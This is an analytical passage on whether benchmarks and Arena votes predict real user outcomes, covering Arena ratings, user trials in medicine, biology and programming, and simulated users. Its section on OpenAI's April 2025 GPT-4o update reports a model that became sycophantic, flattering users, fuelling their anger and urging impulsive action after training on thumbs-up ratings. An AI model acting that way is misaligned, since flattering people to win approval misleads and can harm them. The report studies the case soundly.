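Someone has to decide which of a model's replies are good, and many developers leave that decision to users. When developers claim that a benchmark predicts something outside itself, they most often mean that it ranks models as users do. The users' ranking usually comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

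A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles the Elo system in chess. Each language model gets one number, and the gap between two numbers gives the chance that one model beats the other. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. If model A leads model B by *d* points, then

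*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,250. Then *d* is 50, 10^(−0.125) is 0.75, and A should win 1/1.75, or 57%, of the votes that pick a winner.

The ratings are the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be rated against each other without a direct comparison if both have been compared with the same other models. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would leave them unchanged. A rating therefore can't show how many of a model's answers people found acceptable.

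### Benchmarks built to match the votes

Arena needs at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. In 2024, researchers published automatic benchmarks meant to reproduce the ranking without waiting for votes, including Arena-Hard, WildBench and MixEval. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and a language model judges the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard's scores and Arena's.

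With a correlation that high, the spread of the models' scores matters more than the number of models. Even with ten models, Fisher's 95% interval would run from 0.94 to just under 1. But by the range-restriction formula given earlier, the correlation would fall from 0.986 to 0.92 among models with two-fifths of the full spread in scores, and to 0.76 among models with a fifth of it. At 0.76, the benchmark would still be useful, but it would put only about 78% of pairs in the right order.

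Singh and colleagues describe Arena-Hard as a test set drawn from the same distribution as Arena's own prompts, which also makes agreement between the two easier. Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena is good evidence that an AI judge can stand in for Arena's voters on the kind of prompt they write, but weaker evidence that the benchmark would predict what another product's users prefer.

Singh and colleagues found another limit when they trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on the other tasks they looked at. Arena objected that this result can't show a gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test without human votes.

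The objection is fair, but it also counts against the benchmark. If doubling a model's Arena-Hard score doesn't show that people would vote for it more often, a developer can't rely on the benchmark to tell whether a change in training pleased users. A correlation across existing models doesn't show what happens to votes when someone deliberately raises one model's score.

### Preferences of paid annotators

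In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary benchmarks, not designed to match votes, also track human preferences. They used four sizes of Llama 2, an old Meta model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared its answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. The prompts included a question about how to make minestrone and a request for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the user's space.

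Most of the 160 benchmark scores correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. But preferences on safety prompts, and on prompts designed to draw out harmful or dishonest answers, mostly correlated negatively with the scores. A developer who picked the version with the best general scores would have tended to get one that did worse on those prompts.

The study used many annotators, but its correlations rest on only four models. With four models, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to almost 1, using Fisher's method. Two unrelated measures have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models identically. Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 human scores, so chance alone could produce about 370 perfect matches among the 8,800 pairs. The four models also differ mainly in size, so any two scores that improve with size will correlate.

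Three underlying dimensions are always enough to account for correlations across four models, whatever the benchmarks measure. The researchers found that three account for their whole table of correlations, and they read the largest as general ability. They also fitted a prediction rule to three of the models and applied it to the fourth, and the predictions mostly came close. They rightly warn against reading too much into this, since a 34-billion-parameter model is easy to predict from smaller and larger models in the same family. The study makes a general link between benchmarks and preferences plausible, but it can't show how strong the link is among models from different companies.

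### Who votes, and on what

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, which is closer to real use than having paid annotators judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. But the visitors are volunteers on a site for comparing chatbots. Arena's *FAQ* describes them as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and since each has at least one, at most 30% went beyond the first exchange. These votes can't represent people who talk to the same chatbot every day.

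Difficult professional questions are also rare. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that 5.5% of all prompts are expert-level. A hospital would learn more from Arena's separate ranking for medicine and healthcare than from the overall one, but voters there still choose the answer they prefer and may not know which is correct.

In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. These comparisons have longer, harder prompts and include earlier conversation, so they should resemble real use more closely. They also introduced two new biases, because voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

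Voters' standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change in that time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors can't be the whole explanation. The rise persisted after controls for language, topic and difficulty, but the log contained no prompt text, so harder questions could still explain some of it.

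The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Over the whole period, the models on the site improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of the votes against one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Votes are a reasonable criterion for ranking models but a poor one for measuring satisfaction over time. A company whose approval rate dropped from one year to the next couldn't tell from that figure whether its model had got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. When they estimated the change in users' standards from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

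### Length and style

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, even if it is no more helpful. Arena tries to remove this influence by adding a term to its rating formula, a method it calls style control. Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points, but A's answers are much longer, and Arena estimates from all the votes that this difference in length is worth 30 points. A's adjusted lead is then 20 points, and its expected share of the votes falls from 57% to 53%.

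Whether adjusting votes for answer length makes them a better criterion depends on why people prefer longer answers. If people prefer them because they look thorough, the adjustment reduces a bias. If longer answers include a step the user needed, the adjustment removes part of a real difference in quality. Votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers would also have to check whether people who read the longer answer complete their task correctly more often.

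Arena also found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so it went back to unadjusted ratings for search while it studied the difference. Using an AI judge in a benchmark may add to the problem, because any bias toward long answers that the judge shares with voters will raise the correlation between benchmark scores and votes.

### Choosing which version to publish

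A company can also test many versions of a model on Arena under code names and release the one that does best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the 2025 release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. The scores of unreleased versions stayed private.

Some of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlap, so nothing had gone wrong. The scores were consistent with each other, but anyone going by rank alone would still have thought one copy was better than the other.

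Singh and colleagues disagree more sharply with Arena about how much a company can gain by testing several versions. They ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

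A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. Among 50 identical models, the highest rating would on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. New votes after release would then gradually remove this advantage.

New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. Two versions of another model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, although these margins of error also overlap slightly. Arena considers such choices useful because they help companies find their best model, which is true if "best" means the one Arena's visitors prefer. But the winner among 27 versions may be the one with the most appealing manner, and new votes from the same kind of visitor will confirm the choice. A high rating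 therefore becomes weaker evidence of anything else as a company selects more for votes.

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 in Arena from the one it released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and then added the public version (Willison, 2025). Willison complained that Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues did not address the problem of companies submitting dozens of models and keeping the losing scores private.

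Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions in private. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the chance that a version scored well by luck, but not the problem of companies choosing the version that is best at winning votes.

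### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of good test scores and user approval being misleading is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

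OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new model before release. The results of its structured tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the old model. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because these users seemed to like it.

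The structured tests agreed with user ratings, but the ratings left out how responses affected people later, which makes them a deficient criterion in the sense explained earlier. People can enjoy agreement when they rate it and still be worse off for it. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Training on user ratings probably made them a worse criterion. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up will tend to get one in the trial, whether or not its answers have improved.

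OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so the case doesn't show that structured tests can't predict it. The case also doesn't show that expert testers are generally better judges, because nobody has reported how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. User feedback was still useful, since it was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI gives no figures for how much users liked the update or how much more sycophantic it was, so outsiders can't estimate how misleading the ratings were.

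Arena has since added outcomes other than votes. In June 2026 it began ranking AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, and in July it launched a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy. Measures based on user behaviour also need checking. Until September, Arena's score for responding to corrections counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well.

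If a benchmark agrees with Arena's ranking, a developer can use it to predict inexpensively which models Arena's visitors would choose, at least when the models differ widely in quality. That may be enough for a company that wants people to like its chatbot when they first use it. The prediction doesn't show how often a model makes errors or causes harm, and it is least reliable for a model whose developer trained or selected it to win votes. A clinic that wants to know whether a chatbot will improve patients' understanding of their medication has to measure that understanding.

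## Whether test scores predict what people achieve with a model

A few research teams have measured what people achieve by giving some of them a model, giving others none and comparing the results. Their findings bear on a common argument: the model scores well by itself, so people will do well with it. The argument relies on four premises that usually go unstated:

1. The user gives the model the facts that the test question contained.
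2. The model replies to the user as it did in the test.
3. The user understands the reply and can tell which part of it matters.
4. The user acts on it.

Suppose a test question describes a child with a fever and a rash that doesn't fade when a glass is pressed against it, and the model correctly names meningitis. A father at home may not know about the glass test, so he mentions only the fever and the rash. The model may then list a virus, an allergy and meningitis. He may assume it's the virus because it comes first, or recognize the danger but decide to wait until morning.

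*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) sorts such premises by the data needed to check them. A task assumption is about the conversation, for example that patients write the same kind of message as the doctors who wrote the test. Researchers can check it with transcripts and can often fix a failure by changing the benchmark. An outcome assumption is about what happens outside the conversation, for example that the father drives to the hospital, so checking it requires data on people's decisions or health.

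Under their formal definition, researchers can check a task assumption by testing whether prompts and replies have the same joint distribution in the benchmark as in use. With enough data, almost every benchmark would fail this test if it were applied literally, if only because users make more typing errors than test authors do. A forecaster needs to know how much the difference reduces predictive accuracy.

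Even if all four premises hold, people might have done just as well without the model. Judging its benefit therefore requires measuring how the model performs alone, how people perform with it and how they perform without it.

### The Oxford medical trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford collected all three figures for medical advice. They released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the trial the largest user study of language models for helping the public make medical decisions.

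Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. The text includes an important symptom (it hurts to look down) along with misleading details (he drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams). The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

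The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

VentureBeat reports that the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with at most 34.5% for people using them and 47.0% for the control group. It adds that the control group was 76% more likely to name one, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, since 47.0 is only 36% higher than 34.5. It also reports that the models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with at most 44.2% for people using them, which was no better than the control group.

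The models' own scores were therefore at least 60 percentage points too high as a prediction of how often users would name the condition, and at least 12 points too high for how often they would choose the right action. The second gap is smaller partly because the models did poorly on that question even without users. Choosing the right action also matters more for safety, since someone who calls an ambulance but misidentifies the condition still gets to hospital.

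Participants did not always give the model all the information in their scenario. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pain after a takeaway but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

In other conversations, the model's advice changed with small differences in wording. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026) describes two participants with the symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

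The largest measured drop in accuracy came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. GPT-4o suggested at least one in 65.7% of its conversations, yet at most 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one. So in at least 31% of cases, the model suggested a relevant condition and the participant didn't report it. *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Business Standard article by a GP who co-authored the trial, says participants didn't always notice or remember the relevant condition.

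The models' replies were also part of the problem. According to the University of Oxford, they often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and a patient who is given the right condition among several wrong ones still has to do much of the diagnosis. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users. The researchers read only about 30 conversations in detail, so the estimate is rough if it comes from those.

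They also tried simulated patients, giving a second language model the scenario and telling it to play the patient, use everyday words, keep its messages short and draw on no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. That is far below 94.9%, so a developer who had tested with them would have noticed a problem. But it is also above the control group's 47.0%, so the developer would have concluded that the chatbot helped people name their condition, when real users did worse than the control group.

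Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to divide up the gap between model and user. They began with the models' 95% on the doctors' text. When they replaced that text with single messages written by participants, accuracy fell to 83%. In full conversations it was 64%, and in the participants' final answers 34%. The losses add up as follows:

95 − 34 = 12 (who wrote the message) + 19 (conversation instead of a single message) + 30 (the user's final answer).

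They attribute the first 31 points to task assumptions and the other 30 to outcome assumptions, and conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap. They warn that the figures may not generalise and that each share depends on the order in which a researcher relaxes the assumptions. They add that the task total stays at 31 whatever the order, but this holds only if the user's answer is always measured last. People might pick out a correct diagnosis more often from one clear reply than from a long chat. If so, measuring the user's answer first would give a smaller loss than 30 points.

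Those 30 points also measure less than their label suggests. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account by Raman and colleagues, gives the example of a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis. Participants in the trial answered questions about an invented illness, and nobody observed whether a frightened person would go to hospital. The 30 points therefore mostly measure whether participants noticed, believed and reported a condition.

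Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University group that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from how they ask about their own health. This could bias the result in either direction. Someone with real stomach pain can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts, while a participant can only reread the scenario. But pain and worry make it harder for people to describe their symptoms well.

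The trial also used old models. OpenAI told CNA that it had retired the model tested in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. The GP replies in *Business Standard* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Neither cites a repeat of the trial. Since the old models scored 94.9% alone, a newer one can't improve much on that part of the test. Any large gain for users would have to come from a newer model asking better questions and writing clearer replies, which may well happen.

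### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Much of the evidence comes from written tests, on which the leading models have outscored experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps people do the work by hand.

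The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had picked the models for their scores on written tests of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and used versions without the usual safety filters.

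The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, cloning and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

This result rules out very little because there were only nine successes in total. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting much higher success rates. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

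Results on the individual tasks were more favourable. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. In a post hoc analysis of all the data, the researchers estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models most likely provide a modest benefit, smaller than the forecasters expected.

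Several of the four premises seem to have failed. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Experts wrote the test questions in technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Many of the skills were easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

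Novices gain far more from models when the task is a written test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on several biology benchmarks. Average accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, and the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with models. On one coding task, the average score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them. The only exception was a long-answer virology test, on which the two groups did about equally well.

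In that study, novices using models often scored close to or above the models alone, so people don't always do worse than the model they are using. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a benchmark predicts assisted performance better when the person must produce the same kind of answer as the model. The two studies differed in other ways, so this is only a partial explanation.

### Experienced programmers

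Unlike the patients and novices in these trials, programmers can check much of what a model gives them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The best models of the time could solve between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software.

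Sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For most of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut task times by 24%, and afterwards they still thought AI had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

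Earlier experiments with people had also suggested that AI speeds up work. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. But that task was self-contained, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. The tasks in the METR trial belonged to mature projects with about a million lines of code and strict standards. Even an experiment with people can therefore mislead if the task is unlike their ordinary work. Becker and colleagues don't claim that the slowdown applies to other developers or later models.

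One reason for the gap between benchmark and trial may be that SWE-bench uses a program to grade the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pieces of code from five models. They also reviewed 47 solutions that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing which code came from an AI. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%.

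After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still, on average, about 24 points below the benchmark score. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests. Some of it was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem. The models had only one attempt and received no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable code. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with a score of 60% can handle 60% of real problems.

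The 2025 slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long a single task had taken.

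METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless reads the data as suggesting "material acceleration" from recent models. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, so that conclusion depends on METR's argument about the missing developers and tasks. The argument is persuasive about the direction, because the people and tasks that dropped out were mostly those expected to gain the most, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

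Asking developers how much AI speeds them up isn't a good substitute for measuring it. The developers in the first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who know the trial's result well, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

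### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, provides evidence that a model can help people in real work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must open and acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but still makes every decision.

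Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is about one visit in 18 spared a diagnostic error and one in 14 spared a treatment error. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Several of them work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the result.

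The benefit of the advice depended heavily on how Penda delivered it. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct, practical advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically when clinicians were making decisions, adjusted it to avoid needless alarms and encouraged staff to use it. The benefit grew after that encouragement began, though none of these changes would have changed GPT-4o's score on an exam.

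The four premises are also easier to meet in these clinics than in the Oxford trial, because a trained person examines the patient and writes down the relevant facts, the tool comments on their draft decision, and a red signal is hard to overlook.

But better notes and decisions don't necessarily make patients healthier. The doctors rated written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

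A later trial at Penda addressed this directly by randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, according to ReachMD, a medical news site. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes for the more than 9,600 patients. A single case can't show what happens on average, but Michigan Public (2026) tells of a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with keeping her from sending the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

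This result is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm. With about 4,800 patients in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more, and accounting for the grouping of patients by clinician would widen it. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a tool that prevented a fifth of all failures would help only 4 patients in 1,000 by this measure. A short follow-up might also miss benefits such as the early diagnosis of a heart defect.

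Raman and colleagues describe a similar split in a study by Abaluck and others. Health workers reconsidered their diagnoses and choice of tests after seeing a model's advice, and the notes they wrote with its help got better ratings. But the workers became no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

### Whether scores rank models by their benefit to users

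The Oxford trial is strong evidence that people can do much worse with a model than the model does alone. But test scores that greatly overstate what people achieve with models can still rank those models correctly, so such results don't show that scores fail to predict which model will help users most, although people often cite them for that claim.

The model with the higher test score could also produce worse results for users. Suppose model A gives the right diagnosis in 90% of conversations, but includes it in a long list, and only 40% of the users who receive it pick it out. Model B gives the right diagnosis in 80% of conversations and states it plainly, and 60% of the users who receive it pick it out. Then 36% of A's users end up with the right diagnosis, compared with 48% of B's.

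Almost nobody has tested which of these is closer to the truth. The biology participants could switch between models, the developers could use any AI tool, and Penda's tool ran on one model. The Oxford trial compared three models, but two unrelated measures would rank three models in the same order one time in six by chance. ChatBench, in which people answered benchmark questions with a chatbot's help, compared only two.

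A benchmark that ignores speed could rank models in the wrong order for Penda's clinic. Penda's team accepted that slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, might do better on difficult health questions. They still preferred a fast model, because clinicians can't use advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

METR's review of code comes closest to testing whether test scores rank models correctly. Code from the five models passed the automatic tests on 30 to 63 of the 95 problems, depending on the model. Passes and maintainers' approval both rose substantially from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, passes rose from 51 to 60, but approval hardly changed because most of the additional passing code was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passes than Opus 4, but its code was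 better. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one more pass than Opus 4, but METR rated its code quality as substantially lower than that of Anthropic's models.

In this small sample, benchmark scores reflected large differences between models but were a poor guide to small ones. Approval also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the benchmark at their release. A maintainer's approval is also not the same as a benefit to the user, because a developer may be able to tidy up rejected code in ten minutes and still save an afternoon of work.

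## Simulated users as stand-ins for people

The Oxford trial needed more than a thousand participants, and no developer can run a trial that size for every update. Many researchers and developers therefore have a second language model play the user. In the Oxford trial, however, simulated patients produced better results than real participants did.

### How a simulated user works

Setting up a simulated user for the refund conversation described at the start would involve five parts:

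1. The persona says who the person is, for example a retired teacher who is short with strangers. Some simulators get nothing more specific than "a human user".
2. The goal is what the person wants: a refund for Friday's ticket or, failing that, a seat on a later train.
3. The hidden facts are things the agent can learn only by asking, such as the booking number.
4. For turn-taking, a program sends the simulator its instructions and the conversation so far and asks for the next message. It passes that message to the agent, which may look something up before it replies, and then the cycle repeats.
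5. The stopping rule ends the conversation, either when the simulator produces an agreed signal or when it reaches a limit.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) required simulated users to continue for four turns, let them stop after that, and ended every conversation after ten. The researchers also had to keep the simulators acting as users, because developers train most language models to answer requests rather than make them. OpenAI's models played the user better when the program swapped the "user" and "assistant" labels in the transcript, so that the simulator's own messages appeared as the assistant's.

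All these choices can affect the score. An agent will score higher with a simulator that rewords its request after every misunderstanding than with one that gives up.

### Plausible, representative and predictive

A simulated user is plausible if people think a person wrote its messages. It is representative if its conversations have the same mix of lengths, omissions, moods and mistakes as real ones. It is predictive, or has criterion validity, if a model's score with it matches the model's score with people.

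Simulated users can write messages that each look realistic and still fail to predict how a chatbot performs with real people. Suppose a chatbot recognises meningitis in 90% of conversations in which the patient mentions a stiff neck, and in 40% of the rest. Every simulated patient mentions it, in words that any doctor would find natural, but only 30% of real patients do. The chatbot then scores 90% with simulated patients and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55% with real ones.

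Simulated patients seem to have this kind of problem. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, asked people to tell the replies of 44 virtual patients from those of real ones. Participants recognised the virtual patients' replies less often than chance, but the virtual patients wrote more formally and showed less emotional variation. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Across 17 models, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people with the same total differ in which symptoms they have. Larger models and different prompts didn't remove the difference, though giving the simulator a real person's symptom profile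 reduced it.

Rating conversations one at a time is a common way to check a simulator, but it can't reveal this lack of variety. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of medical agents, two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the patient's turns. This is good evidence that the simulated patients are plausible, but almost no evidence that the simulation predicts what happens with real patients. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots, warns that even the ratings are hard to interpret, because clinicians may compare the simulated conversations with talk therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

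### ChatBench

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, collected the data needed to check whether a simulator is predictive. They built conversations around 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. Paid participants saw a question, discussed it in their own words with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and then chose an answer, earning a ten-cent bonus if it was right. Some had to try the question alone first. The full dataset has 7,336 conversations, and the main results come from a study with 650 participants.

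The models' own scores predicted their users' scores better when the models could answer freely. A model's accuracy on a subject then differed from its users' accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points when it had to reply with a single letter. Even with free answers, GPT-4o's lead over Llama was much larger when the models worked alone than when people used them. It was 25 points for the models alone, 9 points with users who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points with users who had tried the question first.

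For individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users' answers had followed the same distribution as the model's, so chance variation can't explain the low figure.

Only 34% of conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user copying the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. When users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself, GPT-4o had given them the correct answer only 36% of the time. Users had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information that a maths problem needed. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, many users failed to report a condition that the model had named. Conversation sometimes helped, especially with Llama, because users caught a mistake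 or led the model to an answer it couldn't reach alone.

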